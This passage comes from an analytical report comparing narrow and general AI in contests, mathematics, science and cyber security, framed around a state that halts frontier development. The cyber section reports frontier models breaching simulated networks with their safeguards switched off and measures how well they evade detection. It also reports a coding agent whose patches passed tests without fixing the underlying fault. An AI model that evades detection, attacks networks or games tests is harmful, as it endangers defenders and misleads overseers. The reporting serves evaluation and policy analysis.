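The successor, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem from the original text, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

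| System | How OpenAI chose the submissions | Limit per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | The hand-built procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation spent | 50 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. The hand-built procedure added nearly 60 points to o1-ioi's score, but o1-ioi still finished in the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions it scored just above the gold threshold, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it. The more general model learned to do some of this selection on its own. When a problem's answers were hard to check, it often also wrote a slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

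On Codeforces, a programming contest website, all the specialised work together raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214. The more general o3 reached 2724.

Hand-built methods may still be useful despite these results. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1 and tested it on the 2024 problems only after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. It also did not try the o1-ioi procedure on o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia later used a similar procedure with gpt-oss-120b, an open general model. They had it write large numbers of programs, then grouped these by behaviour and ranked them much as OpenAI had. They reached gold level at the 2025 contest, the first time anyone had done so with an open model. A halting state could do the same with a model trained before the halt, because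 the method needs no new training, though it does need a lot of computation each time it is used.

In OpenAI's tests, the general training also helped with ordinary software work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects, o3 improved on o1 by 22.8%, again without any contest-specific procedure. The benchmark is now much less trusted, because an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found flawed tests and signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

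### Mathematics: from AlphaProof to research problems

Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It learned by trying to prove millions of statements and keeping what passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines with a program that deduces what follows from them. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof took up to three days for some of the others, after people had translated them into Lean. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

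A year later, OpenAI and Google each reported 35 points, enough for gold, with general language models that read the 2025 problems in ordinary language and wrote proofs within the time limit. Google's model was somewhat specialised, because the company had given it worked solutions and advice on Olympiad problems. Harmonic, an American start-up, also solved five of the six problems that year with a specialised system built around Lean. General models had therefore matched specialised systems by 2025 but not yet surpassed them.

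Later results come from FrontierMath, a collection of problems well beyond a school contest, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, at about 5% when it launched in July 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, claims 98%. A table from the announcement, reproduced by the software company Vellum, gives 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. All three are general models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so its figure should be treated with some caution, but Claude Fable 5.1's very high score suggests that the progress is real.

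General models have also produced new mathematics, which is different from scoring well on problems with known answers. OpenAI says that a general model with no special training for mathematics solved an 80-year-old geometry problem of Paul Erdős, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten results with an internal version of Astra would have cost about $2,000 at the prices the company charges for Sol. OpenAI used far more resources on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean.

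On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from an unreleased general model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The number of groups suggests that the model failed on most of the problems, though one group may cover several.

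These results have been only partly verified. Many of the October proofs exist in Lean, which is strong evidence that they contain no logical gap. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and OpenAI concedes that the results not yet in Lean may contain errors. By 7 October, mathematicians outside the company had had only a day with the manuscripts. They have had longer with the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it.

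### Why chess is different

A chess program can simulate any move exactly with very little computation. There are usually a few dozen legal moves, the rules never change, and the result of a game makes clear who played better. A program can therefore generate unlimited training data by itself, and every improvement is useful again in the next game. A language model, by contrast, uses most of its capacity for knowledge unrelated to chess.

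Programming contests are only partly like chess. Running a program takes little compute, but the official tests are hidden and each problem needs a different idea. OpenAI's engineers could automate how o1-ioi selected programs because that step is much the same for every problem. They could not specify in advance how to solve a new problem, and o3's broader training helped more with that.

Lean can check a proof exactly, but finding one is still hard. Each step allows endless possible moves, and a failed attempt often gives little indication of what to try next. IMO geometry problems are more uniform, which is probably why a specialised program could solve one in seconds. In research, the useful idea may come from a distant branch of mathematics, so a model trained on a wide range of texts has an advantage. General models also rely on narrow tools, such as Lean, to check their work.

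General models may do worse at other tasks than their contest results suggest, because developers can train them by trial and error on any task that a computer can score. Much valuable work, such as running a ministry or judging a rival's intentions, can't be scored this way.

### What a contest lead is worth to a state

Stockfish would give a halting state the best chess player in the world, but that lead would end once its rival downloaded the same program. A lead from any narrow tool lasts only if the state keeps the program secret, or if the program depends on data or equipment that the rival lacks.

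The state would also need to find problems that resemble chess. Some exist, such as planning a route or controlling a machine with well-understood physics. For most other problems, it would first have to build a simulator, and a program that becomes superhuman inside an inaccurate simulator may fail outside it. A rival can choose to compete where no good simulator exists.

A higher score does not always bring more power, either. An engine rated 3652 is hardly more useful to someone who wants chess lessons than one rated 3444, but when two companies bid for the same contract, a slight advantage may decide who wins. The proof about fluid flow has not improved any aircraft yet, although one mathematician told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. If it does, engineers in a state that has halted frontier development can use those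 models too, because OpenAI published the proof.

A rival government might not publish what its general models discover. One of the fields in OpenAI's list of ten advances is lattice cryptography, the basis of several new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. A state whose models found a way to break such encryption would have strong reason to keep it secret, and a state that had halted development might go on trusting the broken standard for years.

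## Scientific discovery: AlphaFold, weather models and general research agents

Narrow models do best in the parts of science where someone asks the same kind of question thousands of times and a computer can score the answers, such as what shape a protein has or where a storm will be on Thursday. But scientists also have to decide which questions to ask, notice odd results and combine evidence from different fields, and a rival's general agents should help most with that work.

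### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, though they knew the amino acid sequences of billions.

AlphaFold 2 gets from sequence to shape with the help of evolution. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller. Across many species, the two therefore tend to change together. According to *Starting at Go*, all the leading prediction programs now use this kind of evidence. AlphaFold works in five steps:

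1. Search databases for related proteins and line up their sequences in a table.
2. Start a second table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain, to hold what the program has worked out about how the two lie in space.
3. Pass both tables through 48 blocks of a neural network, which use each table to correct the other. Some operations look at three positions at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A and C can't be far apart.
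4. Place all the amino acids at a single point, then move and turn each one until the chain has a definite shape.
5. Feed the result back into the network and repeat a few times.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results at CASP14, a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 proteins whose structures came out later and had no close match in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

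The effect on later research is harder to measure. The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies science policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite work linked to the program. Stronger laboratories may have adopted it sooner, which would exaggerate both figures.

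Finding molecules that bind to a target, one step in drug discovery, allows a cleaner test. In 2024 the pharmacologist Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used software to pick molecules that might bind to two receptors in the brain, once with AlphaFold's structures and once with experimental ones. With either set of structures, about half of the molecules they tested bound to one receptor and about a quarter to the other. A prediction that takes minutes or hours had replaced months of laboratory work without making the search worse. It is too early to count approved medicines, because AlphaFold 2 has been public for only five years and a new drug often takes more than ten.

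Both states in the scenario already have AlphaFold, since Google DeepMind published its code and its predictions for over 200 million proteins. An archive of protein structures that laboratories had been filling since 1971 made AlphaFold possible. Few other fields have so much data of such consistent quality.

### Weather and materials

Weather forecasting is one of those fields. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. AIFS was trained on decades of reconstructed past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the process using its own predictions, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The centre reports that AIFS outperforms the physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical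 cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

AIFS still depends on a physics-based model, which helped produce both the reconstructed weather it learned from and the starting point of each forecast. It also works on a coarser grid, so it can miss local detail. But a halting state would give up hardly anything in weather forecasting, because general AI has no obvious advantage at predicting variables such as air pressure. A rival's agents might, however, help design the next forecasting model.

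Predicting new materials has been more contentious. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which were predicted to be stable. The system makes candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or trying new compositions. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones, and the network then trains on the results. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

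The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, used DeepMind's data to choose targets and reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed its measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Many were probably known materials whose atoms were less neatly ordered than predicted.

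GNoME does well on computed stability, the measure its developers scored. No one has a comparable score for whether a material is worth making. A chemist has to judge that from the material's cost, its likely uses and what others have tried, and general models might help with that judgment.

### General agents that run narrow models

Google's Co-Scientist is a general system for proposing hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and copies of the Gemini model divide up the work. Some suggest ideas, some check them against published work, and some debate which of two ideas is better and award the winner Elo points, as in chess. Others rewrite the best ideas for another round.

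In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) first used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose five drugs from its top thirty, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease. Of the three they tested, only KIRA6 clearly worked. It halved the survival of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-leukaemic control cells took 180 nanomolar. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would harm the control cells first.

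In a separate test on liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's suggested targets, and drugs against two of them worked in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue.

Researchers in London also asked Co-Scientist how certain stretches of DNA, some of which carry resistance to antibiotics, spread between species of bacteria. The researchers had already found an answer but had not yet published it. In two days Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first, which was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. *New Scientist* pointed out in 2025 that the system had been working with an earlier paper by the same group, which already described this DNA as stealing viral tails.

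It is unclear how much Co-Scientist's elaborate design adds. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary language models on 11 problems, its average rank was 2.36 out of 4, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Its tournament scores improve steadily with more computation, but a language model awards them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the laboratory testing happens outside the system. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) would limit the claim about Co-Scientist to candidates that worked in cells, in an expert-guided setting. Co-Scientist's design does not depend on a particular model, so a state that halts frontier development could run the whole procedure on a model from before the halt.

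AlphaEvolve, also from Google, works on problems where a computer can test the solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model changes a set of programs, a scoring program supplied by the user tests the new versions, and the better ones become the starting point for more changes. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses from circuit design to scheduling work in data centres. Google says that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, a short program, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

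People still have to define what counts as a good solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it led to valid solutions. A state with skilled scientists and an old model can do this work, though a rival's newer agents may learn to write good scoring programs themselves.

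The best evidence on how general and narrow systems combine comes from protein design. Jonah Cool of Anthropic contrasted AlphaFold with agents that work across the whole research process in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Six months later, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) described agents that did much of their work by running programs related to AlphaFold. Anthropic asked two of its general models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design small proteins that bind to 15 targets, many of them medically important. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available specialist programs to generate and check designs, and picked the final candidates. People approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice after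 the first, very long prompt.

Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound to their targets. The models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and all 90 designs for the remaining one, a bacterial protein, failed. Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15%, so a typical campaign would need to test roughly 2,400 to 3,500 designs to find as many that bind. The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others, and Anthropic chose the targets and wrote the report.

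The gap between the two general models matters more for a halting state. When each worked on many targets at once, Mythos Preview, the more capable model, had a success rate of 26.7%, and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. Opus also succeeded against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos failed. The specialist programs may have done much of the difficult work. If so, an older general model can run them nearly as well. A state that halted before general models could manage such a campaign would need human specialists to spend days or weeks on it.

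### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

General agents should have a larger advantage in choosing what to look at than in running tools. Biologists usually search DNA databases with programs that sort sequences by predefined features, and these programs miss oddities that fit none of those features. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested whether language models could find such oddities. They asked agents to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

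About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent reported that a gene in a virus that infects bacteria was next to a series of repeated DNA segments and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credited the agents with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

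The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* noted that other researchers had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system around it. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his group had identified and characterised the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them. He also denied that they resemble CRISPR.

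Mestre's group had been sharing its research with Claude, including drafts of his dissertation, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took the work deliberately. The model might have trained on it, but he thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge directed the search more closely than the company admits. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six researchers on Anthropic's paper were senior molecular biologists.

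Yoon and colleagues report that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This is evidence that an agent spotted them, but the transcripts can't show what the model had learned in training or what its users already expected to find. If Mestre's dates are right, a university group found the system four years before the agents did. The agents' advantage was speed, since Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the same search.

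No one yet knows what the system does. The history of CRISPR gives some idea of how much an early find is worth. Japanese researchers came across its repeats in 1987, the gene-editing tool followed in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment in late 2023. Few people paid attention to the repeats for much of the first 25 years, and agents that read every sequence might greatly shorten that kind of delay. They would shorten the next 11 years less, because those went largely into laboratory work and trials.

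The dispute also raises a security problem, because a halting state's scientists might want to use the rival's better models over the internet, and would then be sending unpublished work to a competitor. Mestre is moving his own work to open models, which a laboratory can run on its own computers.

### Laboratory work, trials and data

Both states must wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, however good their software is. Claude designed a batch of proteins in one or two days, but testing them takes weeks. In the same report, Anthropic describes giving Claude the raw instrument files for a chemical sample. Claude returned finished analyses in about 20 minutes, while the contract laboratory's report had taken four days. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum of the kind Claude analysed. Most of the four days was probably spent waiting,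 so better scheduling might have saved nearly as much time as a better model.

Robots could take over some laboratory work, but Yuval Elani, of Imperial College London, told Scripps News that they are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic is investing in ways for its agents to operate laboratory equipment. A rival that succeeds at this could run far more experiments, although a halting state may be able to build narrow robots for routine ones.

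Clinical trials take longer still. Gottweis and colleagues warn that a drug that works in cells may still fail in patients, because it may not reach the tumour or may damage other organs. Binimetinib, one of the three leukaemia drugs that worked in their first experiment, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease. Anthropic has started a drug discovery programme, but R&D World reports that the company has not said what it would do with a promising candidate that was ready for trials.

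A shortage of data also limits general agents. Even an agent that has read every published paper on a disease lacks the measurements no one has made. Existing data can be hard to use too, and in an essay on agents in biology Anthropic calls for databases that agents can navigate as reliably as people can. A halting state could pay for large, consistent sets of measurements and train narrow models on them. If it kept the data to itself, this would be one of the few ways to gain a scientific lead that the rival could not match with a download.

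These bottlenecks limit how fast a rival can move, but it could still get better at choosing what to test. About one in ten drug candidates that enter human trials reaches the market. If the rival's agents raised that to two in ten, it would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, without making any trial faster. Claude's protein designs are a small example, since a higher success rate made each laboratory test more productive. No one has yet shown a similar improvement in late-stage trials, where most of the money goes.

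A halting state can also work on the bottlenecks directly. Anthropic concedes that many obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. A state that approved trials faster, shared patient records safely and built more laboratories might make up for weaker AI in medicine. This is harder to do for weapons materials, because the rival may keep its results secret and doesn't have to wait for clinical trials, though it still has to make and test each material.

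### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a general AI system that would not be an agent, meaning that it would have no goals of its own and would take no actions in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this "Scientist AI" as a research assistant and a guardrail that could check the actions of other AI systems. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would weigh those theories to answer questions, with estimates of its uncertainty.

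A laboratory could still ask it which experiment would best separate two theories, and then decide whether to run that experiment. This human check would add little delay when experiments take weeks, but a lot in a search like Anthropic's, where hundreds of agents chose their own leads.

So far Scientist AI is mainly a research programme. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, with about $30 million in initial funding and a plan to start from open models. It may use GFlowNets, which his group introduced in 2021. These are neural networks that produce many different candidates and favour the better ones, and researchers have used them to propose molecules. No full-scale Scientist AI appears to exist yet, so no one can say how close the quality of its ideas would come to a frontier agent's.

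Such a system seems very well suited to Tegmark's test of controllability, provided that its developers could show it had no goals. Aguirre's safe harbour would probably cover it too. The MIRI draft is much less favourable, because its limits on computation apply even to systems without agency. Even a version small enough to avoid the ban might need a training method not yet on the whitelist, and research on that method could fall under the ban on work that makes general systems much more capable.

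LawZero's plan to start from open models fits the draft better, because the draft allows some further training of old models. Otherwise the project would need an exemption, which the United States or China might veto for fear that someone would turn the system into an agent by having another program carry out whichever action the system rates best.

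## Cyber attack and defence

A halting state can often benefit from a rival's lead in biology, but a rival that leads in hacking could shut down the state's power grid. The state would have to protect its networks with whatever tools its halt permits, while the rival's general agents looked for ways in. To deny the rival success, the state would only need to keep essential services running or restore them quickly.

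### Fuzzing, proofs and safer languages

Specialised software was finding security flaws long before language models could. One kind, the fuzzer, runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters those next. Google has run fuzzers on widely used open-source software since 2016 through a free service, OSS-Fuzz, which had helped developers fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by 2025. Basic fuzzing needs no AI, so any of the proposed halts would permit it. But a fuzzer can't prove that a program is free of flaws, and it rarely reaches code that runs only after an input has passed a complicated check.

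Formal verification can prove that certain flaws are absent. Engineers write an exact statement of what a program should do and a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a computer checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers verified in 2009. In a later project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, professional hackers started with control of an unmanned helicopter's camera software but could not reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the two apart. But seL4's proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines, and at the same rate its proof would take about 11,000 person-years.

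General models may bring this cost down, since they have become good at writing such proofs. An old model would be fairly safe to use, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. People would still have to check the formal statement, as in mathematics. Proofs about code also don't prevent attacks that rely on an employee giving away a password.

Programmers can also switch to memory-safe languages. In C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes cause many of the most serious vulnerabilities. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. DARPA is funding research on automatically translating old C code into Rust.

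Proofs of software correctness and safer programming languages would be especially useful to a state whose AI has stopped improving. Even a more capable AI can't exploit the flaws they eliminate, so they keep their value as the rival advances.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether machines could find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source software, including programs that hospitals use. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 63 planted vulnerabilities in the 48 projects that counted towards the score. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. An input that proved a vulnerability earned up to two points and a working patch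 up to six, with fewer points for late submissions.

DARPA announced that the systems had together found 54 planted vulnerabilities (77% of the total) and patched 43 (61%). These percentages imply a total of about 70, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues count. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them.

The average cost per task was about $152, according to DARPA, but a task is not a repaired vulnerability. If all seven teams had used their full budgets, they would have spent $945,000, or about $22,000 for each planted vulnerability they patched. That is an upper limit, and a single team would cost much less, because all seven searched the same code.

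Reliability mattered more than cleverness in the final. The winning system, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because it kept running throughout. Two of its competitors performed worse after a challenge based on Wireshark that needed about a terabyte of disk space.

Finalists had to publish their systems, according to the winning team's own paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), but a halting state would have trouble using them as published. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After the researchers moved Atlantis to a new framework, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe.

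The 2025 finalists' systems were only partly specialised. The machines in DARPA's previous contest, which ended in 2016, relied mainly on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which analyses code to find the inputs that lead to a given point. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes those systems as rigid and highly engineered. They exploited only 20 of 87 vulnerable programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), though they had to work without source code. In 2025 all seven finalists relied on general language models to write patches. Only one team had fine-tuned its own model, and it used that model just to find relevant code.

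To see how much the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same projects. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must follow more complicated rules. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzers had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the language models, which could read the code and infer what kind of input it required.

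They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a model from February 2025. Given an input that triggered each vulnerability, it patched 33 of the 63 correctly. It wrote another 20 patches that passed every automatic test but were wrong, often because they stopped the crash without fixing its cause. These made up 38% of its passing patches, compared with 16 to 21% for the two top-scoring specialised systems. The more accurate systems typically tested patches against more inputs, ran a fuzzer on the repaired program or had a model review its own failures.

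The general models therefore provided much of the understanding, and the specialised software made the results more reliable. A state that halts frontier development could build similar software around a model trained before the halt, without further training, but it would need people to review the patches.

### General models against whole networks

To break into an organisation, an attacker usually has to do much more than find a flaw in one program. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

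Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps of AISI's 32-step attack and never finished it. Two months later, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 and was the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

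Even a 30% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

On a network that someone is watching, however, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the rest.

AISI next built a much harder range with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard security practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the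 range and expected it to last, but the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. AISI also saw both models do original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

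AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results overstate what a member of the public could do. A halting state cannot discount them for that reason, because a rival government could switch off the safeguards on its own models. Other limits of the test matter more. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. The range had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them.

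A second evaluation supports the view that active defenders make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (100% average success against 85%) but hardly better at evading detection (52% against 51%). Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, takes its own results as support for OpenAI's decision to put Astra in its highest cyber risk category. One way a model can qualify for that category is by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

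### A fixed model against one that keeps improving

AISI also measures time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, on a set of narrower security tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends, but the institute could not tell whether progress had permanently sped up.

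Suppose that both states have equally good models on the day of the halt. The halting state's model stays as it is, and the rival's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. After t months the rival can complete tasks 2^(t/4.7) times as long:

- after one year, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times
- after two years, 2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34 times

If both sides' models started with tasks that take an expert three hours, the rival's model would be able to do tasks that take about 18 hours after one year and 103 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks, after two. Under the older estimate, in which task length doubles every eight months, the rival's model would handle tasks only 2.8 times as long as the halted state's after one year and 8 times as long after two. The two-year ratio is more than four times as large under the faster trend.

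A ratio of 34 does not mean 34 times as many break-ins. A smooth trend in time horizons can also hide sudden changes. For example, Sol never solved Zero Energy, while Astra solved it in every run that finished.

The trend is also based on a fixed limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the 4.7-month figure is for an 80% success rate with at most 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million on Zero Energy, about 29 times that limit. A halting state could likewise help its old model complete longer tasks by giving it more computation or better supporting software, but the rival could do the same.

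Above all, the calculation leaves out defence. Much defensive work consists of short jobs, such as checking one file or one setting, and an old model can do thousands of these at once. Being able to work alone for 100 hours adds little to such jobs, though it could help an agent find a weakness that arises only from the way many systems fit together.

The halting state might also narrow the gap by using other countries' models. AISI found that a leading open model was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months would hold the rival's lead at a ratio of 1.8 to 2.8 instead of letting it grow every year. But the MIRI draft permits the use of models that predate the agreement, which probably excludes new foreign ones. A rival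 that wanted to keep its advantage could also stop publishing its models.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The halting state would then have to defend itself against criminals and smaller countries using these models, as well as against its main rival.

### The defender's advantages and disadvantages

Defenders can read the source code of their own software, while an outside attacker may have only the finished program. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which both sides can read. Defenders can also fix the flaws they find, and they can test their own systems as often as they like without hiding.

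Defenders should also know their own networks better than attackers do. AISI used this advantage in a two-week exercise, when its staff had several frontier models look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. AISI's staff had the authority to make the repairs at once, but many organisations don't have a full list of the systems they own.

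Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. Operators have to test it before they put it on a hospital's computers or a factory's controllers, and some of their equipment is too old to be patched. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026, which describes energy companies with old systems that were never designed to connect to the internet. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

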